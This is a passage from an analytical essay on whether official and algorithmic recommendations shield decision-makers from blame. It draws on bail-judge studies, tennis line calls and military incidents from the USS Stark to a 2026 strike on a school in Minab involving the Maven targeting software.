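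McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that judges who fear blame have a reason to be harsh, because only their lenient mistakes are visible. Official advice to be lenient is therefore a good test of whether recommendations protect judges from blame, since it endorses the choice that can publicly go wrong.

### What Kentucky changed in June 2011

A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, and a recommendation is advice on what to do about it. The same prediction can support opposite recommendations, depending on how much risk the person writing them will accept. Most tools introduce both at once, so researchers can't tell which one changed a decision. Kentucky introduced them separately, which let Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, measure the effect of the recommendation alone in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025).

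Kentucky's tool was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of a defendant's arrival at jail, a court employee phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The employee could mention the risk level but did not give the score. The judge decided in a few minutes.

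On 8 June 2011 a new state law changed these calls. It recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. The law did not change how risk was calculated. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

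The legislature asked judges to be much more lenient than they had been. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only about a third of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing habits would have applied to scores below 4 instead of scores below 14. The recommendation was therefore a policy choice as well as a use of the data. Similarly, when software proposes a strike on an object instead of only marking it as a probable missile launcher, the proposal implies a view on how high the probability must be to justify a strike.

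### Better information or cheaper mistakes

Albright tests two theories. The first is that a recommendation matters only because it conveys a prediction. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels, so under this theory the law should have changed nothing. The second is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, who can say afterwards that the legislature advised the release. In that case, lenient bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

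The judge in Albright's model cares only about blame. The judge's expected loss from lenient bail is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame for it. The expected loss from money bail is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the judge's loss from jailing someone. To use invented numbers, suppose that jailing someone is a loss of 1 unit, a defendant given money bail has a 60 percent chance of staying in jail, and a bad release brings 10 units of blame. The judge will demand money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 6 percent (0.6 divided by 10). If the recommendation reduces the blame for a bad release from 10 to 6, the threshold rises to 10 percent. A defendant with an 8 percent chance of misconduct now gets lenient bail, although the judge's opinion of that defendant hasn't changed. Hay describes the same mechanism for commanders.

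Albright compared about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because including them would have changed the mix of defendants. Before the law, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail. Afterwards, their rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to that of high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50 percent.

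Some of that increase might have come from judges who were hearing the risk levels for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. Being on the low side of that border raised the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the effect was smaller before the law because some judges weren't hearing the levels, judges were already using them in about 80 percent of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9).

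Both the label and the recommendation changed at the border between moderate and high risk. After the law, defendants just below this border were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it. The gap had been 6.5 points before the law, so the recommendation added at most 6.2 points. The estimate ranges from 4.6 to 6.2 points after allowing for the 20 percent of cases in which judges hadn't used the levels. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the border received lenient bail, so Albright describes the recommendation's effect as an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

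| Defendants | Comparison rate of lenient bail | Increase after the law | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk, uncorrected | 31 percent | 15 points | About 50 percent |
| Just below the high-risk border, uncorrected | 16 percent | 6.2 points | About 40 percent |
| Just below the high-risk border, corrected for earlier use of risk levels | 16 percent | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30 to 40 percent |
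| Misdemeanour arrests with no risk factors | 66 percent | About 15 points | 22 percent |

The 50 percent and the 30 to 40 percent describe different groups of defendants, so the correction did less than the two figures suggest.

The correction is also somewhat fragile. The 80 percent estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the law. If judges actually used the levels in only half of cases, the recommendation's effect at the border could be as small as zero under the same method.

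The last row of the table avoids this problem and is the best evidence against the information theory. A judge can see without a checklist that someone with no criminal history, arrested for a minor offence, is low risk. The recommendation gave judges almost no new information about these defendants, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points.

### Cover or obedience

Albright could observe the judges' decisions but not their reasons. Some judges may have wanted cover, while others may have thought they should respect the legislature's right to set bail policy. A recommended option can also become the normal one, which busy judges follow to avoid having to give a reason. The law might also have persuaded some judges that jailing people did more harm than they had realised. Each of these explanations would have increased lenient bail in much the same way.

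Albright's evidence about cover is anecdotal. In New York City, judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics argued in part that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case is closer to an officer's failed override, because critics used the ignored assessment against the official. But it can't show how they would have treated an official who had followed a mistaken assessment.

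Albright has become more cautious in describing the mechanism. In the abstract of her March 2024 draft, she suggested that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover" and put the effect on marginal cases at 50 percent. In April 2025 she wrote of reduced liability. In a later abstract, whose wording best fits the evidence, she says only that the results are consistent with "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include the consequences of defying a legislature.

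In percentage points, the recommendation had about as much effect on first-time defendants with minor charges as on low-risk and moderate-risk defendants in general. This is slight evidence against the idea that judges used it as cover. If they mainly wanted protection from blame, it should arguably have mattered most for defendants likely to get the judges into trouble. The pattern looks more like obedience or habit, although it could also arise if many of the minor cases were close calls.

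Even if judges were obeying the recommendation, they still rejected it in more than half of the cases where it applied, since the 31 percent starting rate plus the 15-point increase comes to about 46 percent. They may also have followed it selectively. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) cites earlier research on Kentucky which found that judges ignored advice to be lenient more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The research also found that total releases didn't rise, which is compatible with Albright's results because some defendants who have to post money can pay it and go home.

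Other studies that Albright cites also suggest that recommendations can influence decisions, whatever the motive. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied cases in which officials had made arithmetic errors in calculating the sentence that guidelines recommended. Recommendations that were too high or too low as a result affected the sentences judges gave. That effect can't have come from any special wisdom in the advice, because the errors were arithmetic.

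How the armed forces should respond depends on whether officers follow a tool for cover or out of obedience. Officers who want to avoid blame might change their behaviour if superiors treated reasonable overrides more kindly, while those who think their leaders want them to follow the tool would need to hear from those leaders that disagreement is welcome.

### Judges facing re-election

Elections provide a more direct test of career pressure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little.

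These judges knew the same things about defendants before and after the election, but their jobs were at greater risk before it. The timing fits career protection well and is hard to explain by automation bias, which shouldn't rise and fall with elections. The small change in misconduct also suggests that the extra deference did little for public safety.

In the election study, the algorithm recommended the harsh option, which judges nervous about an election might have chosen for high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. In Kentucky, the algorithm recommended the lenient option, which exposed judges to blame, so general nervousness can't explain why they followed it. The election study is therefore better evidence that career concerns influence judges, while Albright's Kentucky study is better evidence that the recommendation itself does. Neither study shows that judges followed a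 lenient recommendation because it protected their careers.

### Pennsylvania judges who ignored their tool

State endorsement doesn't guarantee that a tool will have any influence. Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a risk tool the state had introduced in July 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Some didn't know their courts were supposed to be using it, and one didn't know how the recommendation would arrive.

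The tool was used in sentencing rather than bail, and it never recommended a sentence. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the risk scores that judges would have seen, leaving only a small box suggesting that the judge seek "additional information" about low-risk and high-risk defendants, usually a pre-sentence report. In many counties judges could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

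Pruss argues that the usual explanation, distrust of algorithms, doesn't fit these judges. Most wanted more data at sentencing, and even some keen supporters of risk assessment dismissed this tool. She blames local habits about ordering reports, the changes the commission had made, and poor communication with judges. Only 15 of the 86 judges she approached took part, and she thinks they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most, so other judges may have known even less about this one. The commission's early analysis found that the tool had made no difference to sentencing.

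These judges had little to gain from following the tool. A suggestion to order a report would be a poor excuse for a bad sentence, and few people would blame a judge for not ordering one. Pennsylvania illustrates that a recommendation provides cover only if it tells someone what to do and other people care whether they did it. Officers would find Maven much harder to ignore because it proposes courses of action and is central to staff work. A commander could still treat a less prominent AI aid as the Pennsylvania judges treated theirs.

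### When most overrides make things worse

Some overrides are mistakes, so deferring to a tool is not always cowardice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova et al., 2023) examines judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the earliest American adopters of a pretrial risk tool. When they overrode the tool, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70 percent made override decisions that were no better than random.

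The comparison is hard because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done after release. However, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released kinds of defendants whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the behavior of those released defendants to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that judges were assessed on whom they released and not on how many.

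On average, overriding the tool raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. If officers were like these judges, pressure to follow the tool would improve most of their decisions, even when they gave in for selfish reasons.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, and general pressure to conform would discourage their overrides too. They would be hard to identify in advance. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

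Angelova and colleagues also found that after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who were plainly low risk. Misconduct rates showed no detectable change. The researchers see the shift toward detention as overreaction to a vivid event, while Albright notes that fear of public scrutiny could also explain it. If it does, fear of blame can make people reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

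This evidence gives much weaker support for following a military tool against one's own judgment when nobody has measured how often the tool is right. Officials can check a bail algorithm against the known behaviour of thousands of past defendants. A targeting system in a new war has no such history, and the enemy will try to deceive it.

### What people have to answer for

Accountability can concern the outcome of a decision or the process behind it. Under outcome accountability, an officer who rejects a recommendation for good reasons still gets the blame if the result is unlucky. Under process accountability, superiors ask what the officer knew and checked, and whether the reasoning made sense. Whether this prevents defensive decisions depends on what counts as good process. If a command thinks good process means doing what the approved software recommends, it will reward the officer who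 never disagrees.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the related question of whether accountability reduces people's errors with automated aids. Participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They could err by omission, missing a problem the aid hadn't reported, or by commission, following its directive when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

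Being answerable can therefore make people check the machine more carefully, which is the opposite of what Hay fears. But participants in the experiment had no reason to use the aid as cover, because the instruments showed the right answer and anyone who checked them could both perform well and defend the decision. An officer often can't find the truth by checking, so being held accountable for accuracy may partly mean being held accountable for luck. The experiment also didn't compare process accountability with outcome accountability, since accuracy and overall performance are both outcomes.

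Even so, it suggests that a command should be careful about what it measures. Officers have a reason to check targets if they must answer for the accuracy of those approved, but a reason to skip the checks if they must answer for the number approved each day.

### Tennis umpires under a machine that can overrule them

Sometimes a machine checks a decision after a human has made it. From 2006, professional tennis players could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would show on a stadium screen where the ball had landed. If the officials were wrong, everyone saw it and the call changed. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared calls in 109 men's matches before players could challenge with calls in 589 matches afterwards. The figures here come from the paper's November 2026 revision. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed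 in both periods, so the researchers could identify mistakes that nobody had challenged.

Officials began calling more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

Almog and colleagues think the officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because those are more awkward to correct. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" was out, the hitter's opponent normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may argue about that decision. During matches, officials also shifted their close calls away from the type of mistake that Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and they reacted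 more strongly after a wrong "out" call.

Overall accuracy did not get worse. Within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing that a machine could correct them doesn't seem to have made the officials careless. However, their error rate on serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points.

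Players could challenge calls mainly at later tournaments, so something else that changed between the two periods might explain the shift. When the researchers looked only at tournaments with matches from both periods, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also can't tell whether officials were embarrassed, had learned from their errors or wanted to avoid arguments.

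Tennis authorities didn't use Hawk-Eye results to evaluate umpires for the first couple of years, but umpires apparently changed their calls during that time. This suggests that a public correction and an argument can change behavior without any formal penalty. An officer may likewise adjust to a colonel's irritation long before anything appears in an evaluation report.

The umpires made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, so the study can't show whether people defer to advice. It is more relevant to after-action reviews, in which investigators compare an officer's decision with what the software recommended. If such reviews mostly expose failed overrides, the tennis results suggest that officers will override the software less often, even when they would be right to do so. Hawk-Eye is accurate to within a few millimetres on average, and a reviewer who treated a targeting recommendation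 as equally reliable would correct some officers who had been right.

### From the courtroom to the headquarters

An elected judge can make an unpopular decision soon after an election and hope that voters forget it. An officer has less time to recover, because superiors write reports regularly and often know about mistakes that would never reach a newspaper. Officers are therefore likely to face steadier pressure than judges. But while most voters will see only a headline about a judge's decision, a superior can ask why an officer overrode the tool, and a fair-minded one might accept the explanation.

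The services could look for their own version of the election effect. If career pressure makes officers defer, they should accept more doubtful recommendations as a rating period ends or a promotion board approaches, and fewer afterwards. That pattern would be better evidence than officers' answers about whether they worry about their careers, but finding it would require records that separate doubtful recommendations from sound ones.

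A judge can point to a public law that recommended the release, but a bad strike may stay classified. Secrecy spares the officer public anger but could also stop a promotion board from learning that the software had recommended the strike. The officer might then have the failure on file without the excuse. The recommendation would offer more protection within the command, where people know what the software proposed.

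Officers are probably more likely than judges to follow official advice, because their superiors can endorse a tool, give them orders and write the reports that promotion boards read. Kentucky's legislature could recommend lenient bail, but it didn't write the judges' performance reports. A similar recommendation could therefore have a larger effect in a military headquarters, even if the Kentucky judges were obeying the legislature rather than seeking cover.

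Bail judges most resemble officers in the time pressure they face, since they also decide in minutes from a short briefing. But a bail judge hears the same kind of case repeatedly, and the Kentucky checklist was simple enough to work out by hand. An officer may face an unfamiliar situation and have little idea why the software ranked one target above another. That officer is less likely to spot a bad recommendation and less able to explain to a superior why he or she rejected a good one.

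The Kentucky results suggest that cover could matter for tools that recommend strikes as well as for those that advise holding back. Kentucky's judges could jail a harmless person without anyone being able to prove the mistake, yet they became more lenient when the state recommended it. Officers are in a similar position, because they can often reject a target without anyone learning that they were wrong. If cover explains even part of the change in the judges' decisions, a recommendation to strike could make officers more willing to approve doubtful targets, even if no superior ever checks the ones they reject.

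## What happened to officers when military systems erred or were overruled

A closer test of Hay's claim would examine incidents in which an officer acted on or against a military system's report or recommendation, and the record shows what happened to the officer afterwards. The handful of incidents that come close to this span more than forty years, and in most of them the system performed a simpler task than Maven does, such as tracking an aircraft or classifying it as a threat.

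### The frigate that did not fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released the report with his opinions blacked out but many of his findings of fact intact.

Stark's crew had plenty of warning. Another American ship, USS Coontz, had been reporting that the jet was flying the pattern Iraqi pilots used to attack ships. Captain Glenn Brindel heard about the jet almost an hour before the attack and told his tactical action officer, the lieutenant in charge of the combat centre, to watch it closely. Stark's own radar operators tracked it continuously from about 21:01. Two minutes later one of them asked to send the standard radio warning, and the lieutenant answered, "No, wait." He assumed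 the jet would pass harmlessly. At 21:05 it turned almost directly towards the ship, but nobody in the combat centre noticed until about when the pilot fired. The ship's automatic gun for shooting down missiles stayed in stand-by throughout, and the crew never fired a weapon.

The automatic tracking feature on the air-search radar was out of order, and the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests. In a published letter, Brindel later admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but blamed the radars and electronics, which he wrote "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. But Sharp had concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

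Brindel had been on the Navy's fast track, with his next post in Norfolk already arranged, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), but the Navy relieved him of command. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for him and the lieutenant, Basil Moncrief, but Admiral Frank Kelso chose a lesser, non-judicial punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Brindel received a reprimand and asked to retire. He had been a captain only since January, so he faced retiring as a commander, which would cost him more than $100,000 in lifetime pension. Moncrief resigned after about eight years' service, too few for a pension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*. The Navy's register reportedly lists Brindel as retiring in 1990 with the rank of captain, so he may have kept his rank in the end.

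The Navy punished the two men for leaving the ship unready to use its systems. Neither had followed or rejected a machine's recommendation. Their punishment fits poorly with the research Kahn and colleagues cite, which found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A warship's captain has a duty to defend the ship, so doing nothing was an obvious failure. The fleet's rules gave commanders the right and responsibility to protect their units, and stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack."

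### The cruiser that did

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis radar and missile-control system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this identification and relied on their own judgment.

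The official record supports only part of that account. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the system's data were accurate. They showed the plane climbing the whole time and sending only a type of transponder code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send it too. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking; people had to decide that. Aegis gave the crew evidence that the plane wasn't attacking, but it didn't identify the plane as an airliner or recommend holding fire.

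The crew's mistake began with a misleading transponder reading. A supervisor queried the plane's transponder from a control panel but left the panel's range setting near Bandar Abbas, the Iranian airfield where the plane had just taken off. The panel displayed a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably sent by a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the plane was an F-14. An officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the route crossed a time zone, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

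A petty officer then began calling out that the plane was descending. His console would have shown it climbing, and the large screens in front of Captain Will Rogers couldn't display altitude as it changed. The anti-air warfare officer, whom Rogers trusted to assess air threats, repeated the report without checking his own console. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.

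Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had known about the plane for less than four minutes. He had already declined to fire when it was 20 miles away. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computer system, he "might not have engaged". The captain of the nearby USS Sides noted the same plane's altitude of 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft.

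Before the report came out, officials told reporters that investigators blamed the sailors and not the equipment, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and that the Pentagon announced nobody in the Navy would face discipline. Rogers stayed in command until May 1989, when he received the Legion of Merit, a high military decoration, for his performance as commanding officer. He then moved to a tactical training group at Point Loma, a reassignment that officials called routine in the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Reassigned to Shore Duty* (1989). He retired as a captain in 1991, and whether a promotion board ever held the shootdown against him isn't public.

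The treatment of the anti-air warfare officer is more relevant to career risk. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, pointed out that a quick look at the console would have exposed the error. He issued the officer a "non-punitive letter of censure", a private criticism meant to teach a lesson without entering the officer's record. Crowe objected that after so much publicity the letter could hardly stay private or avoid affecting the officer's career. He also didn't think the officer was culpable. The Secretary of Defense agreed and ordered the letter withdrawn two weeks after Crist announced it.

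Crowe, the nation's most senior officer, intervened to protect a subordinate who had ignored accurate data on his screen. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that a failed override ruins an officer's career. It also shows that Crowe thought even a private letter could hurt a career if enough people knew about it, which is roughly what critics of zero-defect culture say.

### Why the Navy treated the captains differently

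Stark's operators tracked the Iraqi jet for only about six minutes before the pilot fired his first missile, and the Vincennes crew had only seven minutes between detecting the airliner and deciding to shoot. Crist and Crowe reviewed both investigations, so different senior leaders can't easily explain the different results.

The captains' situations explain much of what happened to them. Brindel was in his cabin when the missiles hit, and his crew hadn't prepared for an attack that intelligence officers had warned about. Rogers was at his post during a gunfight, and several trusted subordinates were telling him that a fighter was diving at his ship. Crowe judged Rogers by what he believed at the time, and thought a captain in battle has to rely on his team because nobody can double-check every piece of data.

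So Rogers had something like the cover Hay describes, but it came from people. He could say his best air-defense officer had told him the plane was a threat, and his superiors accepted that. A commander who followed Maven might hope for the same understanding. But Crowe's reasoning was about a crew that trained and fought together, and a superior might be less forgiving of the same trust in software.

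The nationality of the victims may also have affected how the officers were treated. The attack on the Stark killed American sailors, and Iraq called it a mistake. Most of those killed on Flight 655 were foreigners, and Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. A government defending its conduct abroad has a reason not to punish the captain involved. The investigation can't show whether that influenced anyone.

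The two outcomes also gave other captains in the Gulf a fairly clear career incentive to shoot sooner, whatever Aegis displayed. After Stark, the Navy revised its rules to make plain that commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding". It punished a captain who failed to fire and then decorated one who fired at the wrong aircraft. In the terms of the earlier model, the penalty for wrongly holding fire looked much larger than the penalty for wrongly shooting.

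Rogers may not have been worried about his career. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons Rogers fired, but the deaths of 37 sailors in that attack are enough to frighten a captain even if he isn't thinking about Brindel's pension.

### Patriot crews and a Soviet officer

American Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and believed a wrong classification. On 23 March a crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the plane's identification transponder was apparently not working. The crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system again mistook a plane for an incoming missile.

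British investigators criticised the classification rules, the crew's training and the way the battery was operating, among other things. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. These crews come closest to the case of an officer who follows an approved tool with disastrous results. Public criticism fell largely on the system and its procedures, which seems to have protected them. But there seems to be no good public account of what happened to the operators' careers, so nobody outside the Army can say whether that protection lasted. There is also no sign that they doubted the classification and went along with it to protect themselves.

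On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

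By Petrov's account, his superiors praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. They moved him to a less sensitive post, and he left the military early, though he denied being forced out. He thought they couldn't reward him without punishing the people responsible for the faulty system, some of whom were influential.

If that is correct, Petrov incurred a small version of K, the earlier model's penalty for overriding a tool even when the override is right. His superiors didn't need to object to his judgment, because they could fault him for an incomplete log instead. But most of this rests on interviews he gave years later, and his treatment by a Soviet command is weak evidence of how an American promotion board would treat an officer.

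### Kabul and Minab

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The people running the strike had watched an aid worker's car for hours and mistaken him for a terrorist planning an attack. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

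The Kabul strike shows that officers can escape formal punishment for a fatal targeting error without being able to blame software. No public finding suggests that software recommended the strike, so the case can't show whether following a tool's recommendation protects officers. If superiors are already lenient towards people who erred while following an approved process, an AI recommendation can add only limited protection.

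A case much closer to the question comes from the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, but officials involved in it described its findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

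The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that by about 2017 walls separated the school from the base. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. In early 2026 the site was entered into Maven with its old label, along with other possible targets, and Maven's output included it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

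The officials said some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The officials also blamed the rush to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, and deep cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths. The Pentagon had built up those teams after the Kabul strike. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school.

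None of this means Maven chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack, and public reporting doesn't contradict him, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out. In late October, the inquiry was still unpublished and the AI's exact role was unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

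No one has publicly reported that an officer lost a post, a promotion or even a good rating over Minab. United Nations investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", which could lead to serious consequences for individuals if the Pentagon agreed. But the Pentagon hasn't publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, which would make it hard to punish anyone openly. The lack of reported discipline so far is therefore weak evidence that Maven protected anybody.

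The officials' account suggests that people mistakenly trusted the tool because they thought it was checking things it wasn't. An officer with no interest in promotion could have made the same mistake.

Since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to reject it, according to a person familiar with the work. If the features work, they should save lives. They could also change what officers have to answer for. An officer who wrongly strikes a target can say that the software had checked it, unless the software flagged the target, in which case the officer will have ignored a recorded warning.

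### Comparing the outcomes

| Incident | What the system indicated | What the officers did | What followed | Career outcome on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | A tracked Iraqi jet, later turning towards the ship | Assumed it was harmless and fired nothing | 37 American sailors died | Captain reprimanded and retired; lieutenant resigned |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing plane with a civilian-type code; one misread panel suggested a fighter | Believed it was a diving fighter and fired | 290 people on an airliner died | No discipline; captain decorated; one letter of censure withdrawn |
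| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Friendly planes wrongly classified as missiles | Fired | Three allied airmen died | No clear public record |
| Stanislav Petrov, 1983 | Five American missile launches | Reported a false alarm | No war; the alarm was false | By his account, reprimanded over his log and moved |
| Kabul, 2021 | No known software recommendation | Misidentified an aid worker and struck his car | 10 civilians died | No punishment |
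| Minab, 2026 | A school recommended as a military target | Approved the strike | More than 150 people died | None reported; inquiry unpublished |

If following a system's advice protects officers and departing from it exposes them, we would expect the harshest treatment to have gone to people who rejected a machine's advice and were wrong. Nobody in the table fits that description exactly, but the Vincennes crew come nearest, and the Navy excused them. On Kahn and colleagues' account, this would be a serious counterexample to Hay. On Fogarty's account it is a milder one, because Rogers never knew that the ship's data contradicted his crew's reports, and an officer who read Maven's recommendation and deliberately rejected it couldn't claim the same ignorance.

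The people who followed a machine fit Hay's claim better, since there is no public report of punishment for the Patriot crews or for anyone involved at Minab. But the Kabul and Vincennes crews also avoided punishment, and no software had recommended that they fire. In all the lenient cases, superiors thought, or at least announced, that people had acted in good faith on what they believed. The only Americans in the table whose careers clearly suffered were Brindel and Moncrief, who were faulted for failing to prepare and respond.

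Petrov's is the one clear case of an officer overriding a system, but it supports Hay's argument only a little, because Hay's commander fears being wrong and Petrov got into trouble despite being right.

### The overrides that nobody hears about

All these incidents became public because people died or, in Petrov's case, because millions might have. That makes them a poor sample for judging career risk. If an officer at Central Command had noticed the playground in the satellite images in February and taken the school off the target list, the missiles would have gone somewhere else, and nobody would have learned how many children that officer had saved. The officer's file might contain nothing about it, or a slightly lower rating from a colonel who wanted the list finished.

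An invented example shows how public cases could mislead. Suppose that 1,000 officers each receive one doubtful recommendation to strike. Of the 800 who follow it, 80 are wrong, and 40 of those errors become public. Of the 200 who override it, 50 are wrong, but only 10 of those errors become public, because most missed targets disappear. If superiors punish half the officers in each public group, they punish 20 who followed and 5 who overrode. A study of the 50 public cases would find that the two groups fared equally, even though 25% of all the officers who wrongly followed were punished, compared with 10% of those who wrongly overrode.

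Now suppose that senior raters also quietly withhold a top mark from one in ten of the 190 officers whose overrides never became public. That harms another 19 careers, bringing the total to 24 of the 200 officers who overrode, or 12 percent, compared with 20 of the 800 who followed, or 2.5 percent. Overriding is then almost five times as risky as following, a difference that doesn't appear in the public cases. The bias could also run the other way if raters quietly marked down officers who accepted every recommendation without thinking.

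The Navy's censors removed Sharp's opinions on Stark and the names of most of the Vincennes crew, including the officer whose letter Crowe opposed. An outsider working from these documents therefore can't follow the junior people whose careers were probably most at risk. Public accounts concentrate on the captains, who were unusual because they already held a coveted command and their treatment by the Navy drew national attention.

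Better incident reports would fill only part of the gap. CSET recommends that military units document AI flaws and user mistakes, much as they already report accidents. Those reports would include failed overrides, but they would include a successful one only if somebody reported the bad recommendation as a flaw. An officer who has annoyed a superior by rejecting a target may not want to file that report.

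The captain of USS Sides correctly judged the airliner harmless, and the analyst who studied Minab in 2019 saw that the site had changed. Their later evaluation reports would be better evidence on Hay's claim than either captain's medal or reprimand, but the published accounts of the two disasters don't cover their careers afterward.

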